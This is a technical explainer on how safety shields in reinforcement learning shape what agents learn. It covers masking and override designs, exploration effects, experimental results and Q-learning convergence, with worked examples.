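# How shielding changes what a reinforcement learning agent learns

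## The learning loop with a shield in it

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes and returns a number called the reward, and over many repetitions the agent adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Trial and error is a problem when an error means a crashed drone or a flooded tank. A shield is a component meant to prevent such accidents by letting only the actions it classes as safe reach the environment. Control engineers call much the same device a safety filter. The shield also changes the training, because the agent now learns from experience that the shield has partly selected or altered.

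Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview for *Communications of the ACM*, compare shielding with two other ways to make agents safer. One can design the reward to penalize unsafe actions, or give the agent a separate cost function whose value it must keep low. Neither method blocks unsafe actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark, note that such methods usually produce a safer policy in the end but can be unsafe during training, especially early on.

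### Learning without a shield

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state.

The ledge example, an MDP with two states, shows most of what a shield does to learning. Every episode (one run from start to finish) begins in state A.

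| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | leave | 2 | the episode ends |
| A | walk | 0 | the agent is in B |
| B | careful | 3 | the episode ends |
| B | dash | −10 | the episode ends |

The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, offers one interpretation, in which the agent behaves as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. On the ledge γ is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for nine tenths as much as an immediate one.

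A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The Q-values of the best policy can be calculated backward from B, where careful is worth 3 and dash is worth −10. Walking from A gives no immediate reward but leads to B, where the better action is worth 3, so walking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, compared with 2 for leaving. The best safe value from A is therefore 2.7, which is also the best value overall because dashing reduces the agent's return as well as being unsafe. Since safety and reward do not conflict on the ledge, an agent that ends up with less than 2.7 there does so because of how it learned.

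The agent does not have the table. It has to estimate the values from experience, and the best-known way is Q-learning, which keeps one estimate per state and action and after each step nudges the relevant one toward what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the nudge.

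An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest current estimate, it might never find out about the others. A simple scheme, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all the actions. With ε at 0.2 and two actions in B, the agent still dashes one time in ten there, even after it has learned that dashing earns less reward.

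Whether those exploratory dashes count against walking depends on the algorithm. *Learning to Play* (2026), which teaches reinforcement learning through games, distinguishes algorithms by which action's value they back up, or carry backward from the next state into the estimate for the current one. On-policy learning backs up the value of the action that the policy selected, exploratory or not. Off-policy learning can back up the value of a different action, such as the best one. Q-learning is off-policy. Its formula takes the maximum value over the next actions, which excludes the dash, so its estimate for walking settles at 2.7. SARSA, a related on-policy algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent selects next. If ε stays at 0.2, SARSA values B at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−10) = 1.7 and walking at 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53. That is less than the 2 for leaving, so SARSA learns to leave, while Q-learning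 learns to walk.

The distinction also applies to algorithms that use neural networks instead of a table. *Reinforcement Learning* classifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, as on-policy. It classifies soft actor-critic, which learns a policy together with Q-values, as off-policy. The distinction matters a good deal for shields, because a shield can make the action that happens differ from the one the policy selected.

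### One time step, with and without a shield

Without a shield, the agent observes the state s at each time step, and its policy selects an action a. The environment executes a, and the agent receives the reward r and observes the next state s′. The algorithm updates from the record (s, a, r, s′), called the learning tuple, where a is both the action the policy selected and the action the environment executed.

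*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two standard positions for a shield. A preemptive shield comes before the agent. At the start of each step, it reads the state and removes the unsafe actions from the list of available ones. The agent observes the state and the remaining actions and picks one. The environment executes that action and returns the reward and next state. The learning tuple is still unambiguous, but the agent has fewer options. Many authors call this action masking.

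A post-posed shield comes after the agent. The agent observes only the state and chooses a proposed action from the full set of actions. If the proposed action is safe, the shield forwards it to the environment. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a safe action, and this substitution is called an override. The action the environment receives is the executed action, and the reward and next state returned to the agent result from that action.

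The designer decides whether the agent is told that the shield has overridden its action. In the loop that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the agent receives the executed action together with the reward. But they also consider it a strength of the post-posed design that the agent need not know about the shield, because an engineer can then attach one to a policy that has already finished training. They also propose a less intrusive version in which the agent submits a ranking of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses its own only when every ranked action is unsafe.

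Könighofer and colleagues compare the two positions from an implementer's point of view. A preemptive shield is easy to add to PPO and deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network), because both have masked versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. It can be hard to add to an algorithm with no masked version. A post-posed shield works with almost any algorithm because it only overwrites actions, but if it is integrated carelessly, the overwriting may slow exploration and can break the link between an action and its reward. To help with exploration, they suggest substituting an action close to the one the agent chose, or the agent's second choice.

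### Replacement, projection and masking

The choice of what the shield substitutes is a separate design decision, and Krasowski and colleagues base their classification on it. They start with a verification function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the shield can verify that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise.

In action replacement, the shield replaces an unverified proposal with an action that need not be related to it. The replacement can be a fixed fallback, such as the output of a failsafe controller that brakes, or a random draw from the verified actions. Action projection instead solves a small optimization problem at each override to find the action closest to the proposal among those with φ(s, a) = 1. This requires a meaningful measure of distance between actions, which exists for steering angles but may not exist for actions like "pick up the box" and "turn off the lamp".

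Masking applies φ before the agent chooses an action. With a finite set of actions, the shield sets the probability of each unverified action to zero and scales up the others until they sum to one. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third is unverified, the first two probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the full range of actions onto the verified range, which works if both are boxes with the same center.

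To illustrate the differences, suppose steering commands range from −1 to 1 and the shield can verify only those between −0.4 and 0.4.

| Method | Agent selects 0.9 | Agent selects 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, fixed fallback of 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Replacement, random draw | anything from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Projection | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Replacement and projection leave a safe proposal unchanged. Rescaling changes nearly every command, including safe ones, so a command of 0.2 usually becomes a different value. In exchange, the agent can always use its full range of commands.

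### What counts as safe

Shield designers often write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events follow one another over time. Alshiekh and colleagues use the rule "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds" for a water tank that must stay below 100 liters. Inflow can reach 2 liters a second, so up to 6 liters may enter before the valve can close again, possibly with nothing flowing out. Their shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, since doing so could break the limit several steps later.

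A permissive shield blocks only unsafe actions, while a conservative shield also blocks some safe ones. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields in general as permissive, because they interfere only when the agent attempts something unsafe. This is true relative to the shield's model of the environment, which may be cautious. Suppose that the outflow of the tank never really drops below 1 liter a second. Opening the valve at 94 liters would then bring the level to 97 at most, but the shield would still forbid it, because its model includes the possibility of no outflow. Krasowski and colleagues define the verified actions as a subset of the safe ones, so the shield can block a safe action but never allows an unsafe one, provided the model covers everything the real system can do. They add that a masked agent cannot learn properly if the shield can verify only one or a few actions, because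 the agent then has too few actions to compare.

When every action carries some risk, the designer sets a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The shield allows an action if that probability stays within the limit, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterward. That assumption can fail, as Könighofer and colleagues show with a case that has four steps, a limit of 10%, and a risky action that leads to an unsafe state one time in ten. The risky action passes the test at every step, since the agent could always act safely from then on. But an agent that takes it all four times runs a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield could keep count of the risks already taken, but such rules are hard to compute and tend to be conservative.

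Two demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggest that a shield can speed up learning, but that a stricter one can reduce reward even when it works as intended. Both train a delivery drone on a small grid, using PPO with masking. In the first, the drone has to avoid buildings and a second drone, which the shield treats as an adversary trying to collide. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent never broke the safety rule and converged in a fraction of the time that the unshielded agent took to reach a similar reward. In the second, wind sometimes pushes the drone off course, and the shield limited risk to 0, 3 or 5% over 20 steps. With a limit of 3 or 5%, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield. With a limit of zero, it flew the long way around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. These are toy problems, and because both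 shields were preemptive, the agents never experienced an override.

### The ledge with a shield

The safety rule forbids dashing on the ledge. A post-posed shield enforces it by replacing dash with careful. B has only one safe action, so a fixed fallback and a random draw would both select it, and a preemptive shield would offer only that action. The example therefore shows the effect of the override separately from the choice of substitute.

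From the agent's perspective, the shield is part of the environment. Including it there gives a new decision process, the filtered MDP, in which both proposals in B end the episode with a reward of 3. Walking is still worth 2.7, which is still the most the agent can get from A.

Suppose the agent walks to B and proposes dash, the shield substitutes careful, and the agent receives 3. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the shield chose, in this case careful. Other designs credit the proposed action, and some subtract an override penalty from the reward whenever the shield steps in. If dash gets the full 3, the agent's estimates will rate it as highly as careful, but if only careful gets the reward, the agent learns nothing about dash from the episode.

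Könighofer and colleagues state that algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge behind a shield, as long as the shield's corrections don't change over time. However, an agent can converge to the right value for A and still have no reason to prefer careful to dash in B.

That would not matter if the shield stayed on forever. Alshiekh and colleagues assume it does, and say their post-posed shield has to remain active after training. If someone removes it, the return of a policy that walks and then proposes dash falls from 2.7 to 0.9 × (−10) = −9, when leaving at once would have returned 2. Such a policy shows shield dependence, meaning that it performs well or safely only while the shield corrects it. Whether and how often training behind a shield produces such policies depends partly on how the learning algorithm assigns credit for the override in B.

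## What the agent explores and what it never sees

A shield affects training even when it never overrides anything, because it limits the situations the agent can get into. A learning algorithm can only improve its estimates for the states and actions in its data. The state distribution, which is how often each state appears in that data, depends on the policy and on whatever cuts episodes short. An untrained agent without a shield often fails after a few steps. A shield lets those episodes continue, so the agent spends more time far from the start and finds distant rewards sooner. But the agent never experiences failure, or any state it could reach only through a blocked action.

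### A longer ledge

Suppose the ledge is ten cells long and the only reward is at the far end, ten forward steps away. In every cell the agent can step forward, wait, or step off, which ends the episode. An untrained agent picks each action a third of the time. Waiting only postpones the outcome, so in each cell the agent is as likely to fall as to move on, and its chance of reaching the end is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An average episode lasts about three steps, so the agent needs about 3,000 steps of experience on average, nearly all in the first few cells, before it receives its first reward.

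A preemptive shield removes the option of stepping off. The agent now moves forward half the time and always reaches the end, taking 20 steps on average.

This assumes that an episode can last forever. Designers usually stop episodes after a fixed number of steps, and the benefit of the shield depends heavily on that number:

| Step limit | Chance of reaching the end, no shield | Chance with the shield |
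|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.09% | 59% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 98% |

With a limit of 10, the agent has to step forward every time. The shield makes that 58 times as likely, but it is still so rare that neither agent would learn much.

A post-posed shield produces another state distribution, which depends on the action the shield substitutes. If the shield replaces stepping off with waiting, the agent moves forward only a third of the time and needs 30 steps on average. If the shield substitutes a forward step instead, the agent needs an average of 15 steps.

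The unshielded agent falls about a thousand times before its first reward, so it learns a very accurate estimate of the value of stepping off. The agent behind the preemptive shield never steps off, so it has no examples to learn from. If it keeps its estimates in a table, the entry for stepping off stays at its initial value. If it uses a neural network, the estimate is whatever the network extrapolates from other actions.

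### Grid worlds, a car and a water tank

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning with and without a shield in several small tasks. In a 9×9 grid world, a robot had to visit colored regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15×9 grid world, it had to visit two regions while avoiding an opponent that circled the center. The robot used tabular Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. It received a reward for completing the required visits and a penalty for breaking a safety rule.

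Only the unshielded robots had negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the 9×9 grid, the unshielded robot eventually reached the same maximum reward as the shielded one. A third robot, which had no shield but received a large penalty for unsafe actions, did not reach it, so the penalty was not a substitute for the shield in this grid.

Part of the speed-up may come from extra learning updates rather than better exploration. These robots submitted rankings of actions to a post-posed shield, and after an override the algorithm updated its estimates for the rejected actions as well as the executed one. It therefore made two updates when the robot submitted one action, and up to four when it submitted three.

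The ranking also affected which policy the robot learned. In the 15×9 grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for overrides found the optimal path. The others settled on worse paths. One possible reason is that after most overrides, a robot with a ranking still takes an action that its own estimates favor, while a robot that proposes a single action gets a fixed, arbitrary substitute.

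The other tasks suggest that the effect isn't specific to grids or to one algorithm. A simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block, using deep Q-learning to choose among eight headings. Its shield's only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car improved but was still crashing at the end of the run. In the water tank, the cost of heating depended on the water level and had several local minima, so an agent could easily settle on a level that was better only than nearby levels. Q-learning and SARSA both found the optimal policy with and without a shield, but considerably sooner with one. Alshiekh and colleagues present these results as learning curves and give no figure for the time saved.

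### Two results from Seaquest

The exception in 2017 was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Alshiekh and colleagues used a shield that made the submarine surface in time and kept it from surfacing when it had enough oxygen but no divers on board. With the shield, a deep Q-learning agent that saw only the screen stopped breaking these rules, but its score improved no faster than without it.

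*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) found a clear difference in the same game. PPO agents trained for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. The unshielded agent's training reward averaged 142, while agents behind four different shields averaged between 224 and 377. The unshielded agent managed its oxygen successfully in only 19% of training episodes, so there were many failures for a shield to prevent. The two experiments differ in algorithm, shield and length of training, and we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

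Georgescu and colleagues also tried two algorithms that use a separate safety cost instead of a shield. Both kept the submarine from running out of oxygen, but they learned such cautious policies that their rewards averaged only about 20. So the shielded agents earned more both because they failed less often and because they could keep exploring the parts of the game that gave points.

Results from a second task in the same paper suggest that a shield needs to intervene fairly often to make a difference. In this task, a mine pump has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. Over 200,000 training steps, deep Q-learning averaged a reward of −883 without a shield, −882 with a shield that enforced only part of these rules, and −807 with a shield that enforced both. In later tests under changed conditions, the partial shield overrode 1% of the agent's proposed actions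 and the full shield overrode 40%.

### Recent runs in MiniGrid

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. They trained PPO without a shield and a masked version of PPO with one, and averaged the results over five runs of each.

In one grid, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction of a tile's tilt. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer tried two shields, one that allowed a risk of 1% and one that allowed 0.1%. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

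In the other grid, an adversary patrolled the route to the goal. The shield blocked any action that could lead to capture, however the adversary moved. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent did not learn an effective way to avoid the adversary, and its reward was still low when training ended. On the slippery tiles, by contrast, the shield had mostly sped up learning and reduced falls.

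### Sparse rewards and limited sight

The long ledge is an extreme case of sparse reward, in which the agent receives nothing useful until it has finished most of the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studied six sparse-reward tasks in which the agent also could not observe the whole state. In one task, Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. It observes only whether it is in a trap or at the exit. The paper tested masking with five deep learning algorithms, and its main results come from REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that collects complete episodes and then makes successful sequences of actions more likely.

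An agent moving at random in Obstacle crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. Across the six tasks, REINFORCE without a shield broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes (63%). The shielded agents never broke it, and they generally learned faster.

An agent that fails often can also learn the wrong behavior. In a task called Avoid, the agent had to get past patrolling robots to a goal in the opposite corner. Without a shield, it learned to stay in its own corner, where the robots could not reach it. It scored −100, while the best possible score was +991.

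Carr and colleagues explain part of the speed-up with an environment that has three regions. Region A is safe but has no goal, region B always leads to the goal, and region C can lead to the goal but carries a small risk of disaster. An agent choosing at random enters B in only a third of its episodes. If disaster in C is rare and the route to the reward is shorter there, C may look better than B for a long time. Their shield blocks dead ends as well as dangers, so it would send the agent into B every time. A shield that blocked only dangers would leave A open, and the agent would have to learn that A has no goal.

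In Obstacle, the shield helped largely because it restricted the agent's actions, and not just because it contained information about the environment. Carr and colleagues tested this by giving an unshielded agent the same information. Along with its observation, the agent received a list of the states it might be in and a list of the actions the shield would have allowed. A shielded agent that received only the raw observation still did far better. An agent that is only given the list of safe actions still has to learn, by failing, to choose from it.

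The speed-up was not universal, and the cases where it was small are informative:

- When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the optimal policy in all six tasks even without a shield, so there was less time to save.
- In a task called Evade, the shield often did not restrict the agent at all, and the actions it did block would rarely have caused a collision. It improved learning only marginally.
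- A random agent reached the goal in Evade about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. Eight times as often is still not very often, since a shield that keeps the agent out of trouble does not direct it toward the goal.
- In a task called Intercept, two variants of deep Q-learning had trouble finding the optimal policy even with the shield.

These agents began to break the rule when Carr and colleagues abruptly switched the shield off during training, so learning faster had not made them safe without it.

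### When the shield blocks too much

Suppose a conservative shield on the original ledge forbids walking to B because the unsafe dash is available there. The agent can only leave, and it gets 2 instead of 2.7. Because it never visits B, it can't learn from its data that B contains a safe action worth 3. On the longer ledge, forbidding the forward step in just one of the ten cells reduces the chance of a reward to zero.

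Even a correct shield can have this effect if episodes are too short. In Refuel, another task from Carr and colleagues, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy, and the distance it covers with each move is uncertain. The shield makes the rover go back and recharge before it gets too far from a charging station, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal. When episodes were very short, the unshielded rover did better because it kept going despite the risk and often arrived in under 13 steps. This advantage disappeared as episodes got longer.

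A more serious problem arises when the shield must learn about the environment from the same experience it restricts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that are given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The shield estimates the probabilities from the agent's data and, by default, assumes the worst case consistent with that data. It therefore can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks both, the agent collects no more data on the hardly tried action, so the shield's estimate for it doesn't change.

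Brorholt and colleagues recorded which states the agent visited in a task where an ant has to get around a predator. Over 10,000 episodes, agents behind two shields that used ranges of probabilities found the goal but stuck to a few narrow paths. An unshielded agent, and an agent whose shield used the true probabilities, explored more freely around their routes. With a third shield, which used single estimates instead of ranges, the agent almost never left the area around the start.

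Another task gives an idea of the cost. The agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Agent | Final reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield that uses the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield that estimates the probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The difference of about 10 between the first two agents is the loss required for safety in this task. The further loss of almost 12 brings hardly any additional safety and occurs because the shield has too little information.

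Pessimism did not always make the agent safer, either. In an aircraft task, the agent tended to find a mediocre route early. It had flown that route many times, so the shield had good estimates for it and rated it relatively safe. The shield then kept the agent on this route, even though an unexplored route may have been safer.

It is unclear how often the shield should update its estimates. In the gravity task, updating every 250 episodes led to a reward of −2.32, compared with 12.92 when updating every 2,000 episodes. Early updates may have locked in estimates based on very little data. But in a task with several goals and sinkholes, more frequent updates led to a higher reward, 78.71 compared with 57.93.

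Restricting the agent can still help when data is scarce, provided that the data doesn't depend on the shield. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset without exploring. Shielded methods needed less data than unshielded ones to reach the same performance. With no exploration to improve, the shield probably helped by ruling out bad actions that the algorithm would otherwise have misjudged from a few examples. With small datasets, the shielded methods sometimes learned policies that avoided every unsafe state but never reached the goal. The unshielded methods didn't reach it either, and their policies included unsafe actions.

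In one robotics project, blocking every unsafe action seems to have prevented learning altogether. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, trained a four-legged robot to lead a person who holds on to a rigid harness. Their shield predicts where the robot and the person will be after the next step, and reduces the probability of actions that could cause a collision. The size of the reduction depends on a suppression factor. A factor of 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and a factor of 0 removes the unsafe actions completely, as in masking. The robot learned in simulated buildings with a version of PPO, typically for about 10 million steps. Kim and colleagues then tested each policy with the factor at 0, whatever it had been in training:

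| Factor in training | Collision-free episodes, perfect sensors | Collision-free episodes, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | training diverged | training diverged |
| 0.1 | 96% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 64% |
| 1 | 92% | 72% |

Without a shield in training or testing, 32% of episodes were free of collisions with perfect sensors and 52% with noisy ones. The percentages in the table don't follow a steady trend, so the smaller differences may not mean much. The failure at 0 is harder to dismiss because it happened with both kinds of sensors. Kim and colleagues think insufficient exploration is the likely cause. Masked PPO learned without difficulty in the MiniGrid experiments, so removing unsafe actions entirely does not always make PPO diverge. The guide robot's shield may have been more restrictive because it required free space for two bodies and the area between them, which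 could leave few allowed actions in a narrow corridor.

Both groups dealt with the shortage of experience by allowing some unsafe actions. Kim and colleagues trained the policy for their physical robot with a factor of 0.5 and set it to 0 for deployment. Brorholt and colleagues had their agent choose at random on 5% of its steps from all actions, including those the shield would have blocked. Both methods give up some safety during training, which is easier to accept in a simulator than on a real robot.

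## Convergence of Q-learning under a shield

The experiments so far ran for a limited number of episodes, so they don't show whether the agent's estimates would converge to fixed values if training never ended. On an ordinary MDP, Q-learning converges under well-known conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues argued in 2017 that it also converges behind a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another ordinary MDP. Their argument relies on assumptions about the shield that some practical designs break.

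### Conditions on an ordinary MDP

At each step, Q-learning moves the estimate Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way toward a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The standard conditions for convergence appear in the proofs of Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, a framework in which an agent learns a shield and a policy at the same time. The numbers of states and actions are finite, rewards are bounded, and γ is below 1. The agent visits every available state-action pair infinitely often. Finally, if αₙ is the step size at the nth visit to a pair, then

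Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

The condition on the left ensures that the agent can correct any initial estimate. It fails for αₙ = 1/(n + 1)², where the steps shrink so fast that half of the initial error always remains. If the estimate for careful on the ledge started at 0, it would approach 1.5 instead of 3.

The condition on the right makes random fluctuations die out. A step size of 1/n satisfies both conditions and makes the estimate an average of all targets so far. A fixed step size violates the condition on the right. Brorholt and colleagues used α = 0.1, at which an estimate keeps fluctuating by about 23% of the standard deviation of its targets. Nothing is random on the ledge, so a fixed step size would work there.

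The estimates converge because discounting shrinks errors as updates pass them back from one state to the state before it. If the largest error in the table is 10 and γ is 0.9, the expected target for any pair is off by at most 9. Later targets are off by at most 8.1, and this bound continues to shrink toward zero. A pair that the agent stops visiting keeps its error and passes part of it on to earlier states, which is why the visits must never end.

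### The product for a preemptive shield

A shield can have an internal state of its own. In the water tank, for example, the shield has to keep track of how long the valve has held its setting. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the environment's state s and the shield's state q into a single state, x = (s, q). One time step then works as follows:

1. The shield determines the set of allowed actions, A(x).
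2. The agent picks an action a from A(x), and the environment moves to s′ with the same probability as it would without a shield.
3. The shield moves to q′ according to a fixed rule, based on q, a and what it observes of the environment.

The probability of the next combined state depends only on x and a, so the combined process is an MDP. If both parts have finitely many states, so does the product. Q-learning on this MDP uses the update

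Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ], with the maximum over a′ in A(x′)

The product excludes blocked actions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* defines a shielded MDP this way, leaving the transition for a blocked action undefined. The requirement to visit every state-action pair infinitely often therefore applies only to allowed pairs.

The maximum in the Q-learning update must also exclude blocked actions. Suppose all estimates on the ledge start at 5. A preemptive shield keeps the agent from ever dashing, so the estimate for dash stays at 5. If the maximum included it, the estimate for walking would approach 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 2.7. The agent would still make the right choice on the original ledge, but if the reward for leaving were 4, it would walk when it should leave. Starting all estimates at 0 avoids the problem here,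 but it wouldn't help in a task where every reward is negative, because 0 would then be higher than any return the agent can achieve.

### The product for a post-posed shield

Behind a post-posed shield, the agent still chooses from the full set of actions, and the override becomes part of the transition function. Let ρ(b | x, a) be the probability that the shield executes b when the agent proposes a. If a is safe, the shield always executes a itself. The transition probabilities of the product are

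P′(x′ | x, a) = Σ ρ(b | x, a) P(x′ | x, b), summed over the actions b

and the expected reward is an average with the same weights. This is the filtered MDP from the ledge example. If the agent credits results to its proposals and not to the executed actions, it has to keep proposing dash for that estimate to converge, which is harmless as long as the shield keeps replacing it.

The argument applies to any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs, but the shield can change what the algorithm converges to. With ε fixed at 0.2 and no shield, SARSA's value for walking was 1.53, and it learned to leave. Either kind of shield prevents the agent from receiving a reward of −10 when it explores in B. B is then worth 3 and walking is worth 2.7, so SARSA learns to walk.

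### What happens when the agent can't see the shield's memory

The valve rule for the water tank shows why the agent needs to see q as well as s. The valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds, and the shield does not let it open when the level is above 93 liters. Suppose the agent sees only the level, which is 94 liters, and proposes to open the valve.

If the valve opened one second ago, at 92 liters, the shield keeps it open for two more seconds and the level may reach 98. If the valve is closed because the tank is draining from a higher level, the shield keeps it closed and the level stays the same or falls. Proposing to close the valve can lead to either outcome. The result depends on earlier events that the agent cannot see, so the level alone is not a Markov state.

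To see what this does to Q-learning, suppose the return from 94 liters is 10 if the valve is closed and 4 if it has just opened. The agent keeps a single estimate for both cases, which approaches their average, weighted by how often each occurs. The estimate for opening the valve at 92 liters is then 0.9 times this average, ignoring the immediate reward:

| Visits to 94 liters with a newly opened valve | Estimate at 94 liters | Estimate for opening at 92 liters |
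|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 8.46 |

Opening at 92 liters always leads to the bad case, so its true value is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If keeping the valve closed at 92 is worth 7, the agent should never open it there. But the estimate at 94 rises as the agent opens the valve less often at 92, until opening looks better. The agent then opens the valve more often, and the estimate falls again. With shrinking step sizes, the estimates might settle somewhere in between, but the agent would still greatly overestimate the value of opening at 92.

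Showing the agent whether the valve is open would solve this case but not every case. If the agent proposes closing an open valve at 50 liters, the valve closes if it has been open for three seconds, but the shield overrides the proposal if it opened one second ago. The agent therefore also needs to know how long the valve has been in its current setting. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve to compute the shield has 602 states, or about six per liter, which is consistent with two valve settings and three timer values for each.

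Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the agent has access to the shield's state, although they also say that one strength of the post-posed design is that the agent need not know about the shield. An agent that is still learning behind a shield with memory loses the convergence guarantee if it can't observe that memory.

This kind of information also seems to matter in practice. In a 2022 experiment by Carr and colleagues, REINFORCE converged faster when it received a running estimate of the states it might be in than when it received only its raw observations.

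Shields that limit the probability of an accident can also have memory. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a version of their shield that starts each episode with a risk budget and deducts the risk taken at each step. This shield may allow an action early in the episode and block it in the same state later, so the agent would need to see the remaining budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the current safety level in the state and proves that the resulting MDP has an optimal policy that needs no further memory.

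This solves the theoretical problem but can make the task harder to learn. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the safety-level shield with their own, giving both the true transition probabilities. In one task, ColourBombV2, the agent earned an average return of 19.0 with the safety-level shield and 26.3 with theirs. They attribute the difference to the safety-level shield's action space, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states.

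### When the environment's state is enough

When a shield needs no memory, the agent only has to observe the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues give two requirements for such a shield. The safety rule has to be about single moments, like "the level stays below 100 liters", and not about sequences of events. The shield's current observation also has to be enough to identify which state its model of the environment is in.

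If the valve could change its setting every second, the shield would only have to keep it closed above 97 liters. The level alone would determine which actions are safe, and x would contain no more information than s. The shield on the ledge is also memoryless, since it depends only on whether the agent is in B. In the 9×9 grid world, the rule against hitting walls needs no memory, but the rule against staying on a bomb for more than two steps does, because the shield has to count the steps.

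A designer can also add the missing information to the environment's state. If the tank's sensors reported the valve setting and the time since it last changed, the agent could learn from the sensor readings without access to the shield.

### Why the replacement rule must stay constant

The product for a post-posed shield also requires ρ to stay the same throughout training. The shield can pick its substitute at random, with probabilities that can depend on the combined state and the agent's proposal, but these probabilities must not change over time.

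Suppose a state has two safe actions, worth 3 and 1, and one unsafe action. If the shield replaces the unsafe action with either safe action with equal probability, proposing the unsafe action is worth 2. If the shield later picks the better action nine times out of ten, that value rises to 2.8. If the probabilities keep changing, the agent's estimate of the value may never converge.

For Q-learning, this is less of a problem than the formal condition suggests. As long as the set of safe actions stays the same and overrides carry no penalty, the value of a replaced proposal is an average of the safe actions' values. That average can't exceed the highest of those values, so it doesn't change the maximum that Q-learning uses in its updates. This argument doesn't hold for SARSA, because its updates also use the values of exploratory proposals.

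Könighofer and colleagues suggest substituting the agent's second choice, but this breaks the condition because that choice changes as the agent learns. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this in their proof by treating a whole ranking as one action. The shield's response to a given ranking then stays constant, but the agent has many more actions. A robot with four moves that ranks three of them has 24 possible rankings in each state. The robots in their grid-world experiments updated estimates for individual moves, so the proof does not directly cover them.

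### A shield that changes during training

Changes to the set of safe actions are more serious. Suppose a post-posed shield on the ledge is too conservative at first and replaces walking with leaving. If the agent credits the action it proposed, its estimate for walking approaches 2. After 1,000 such proposals, the designer corrects the shield, and walking is now worth 2.7. With a step size of 1/n, the estimate is the average of all targets so far, so it reaches only 2.35 after another 1,000 proposals, even if the agent's estimate for B is already correct. With α fixed at 0.1, it would reach 2.63 after 22 proposals.

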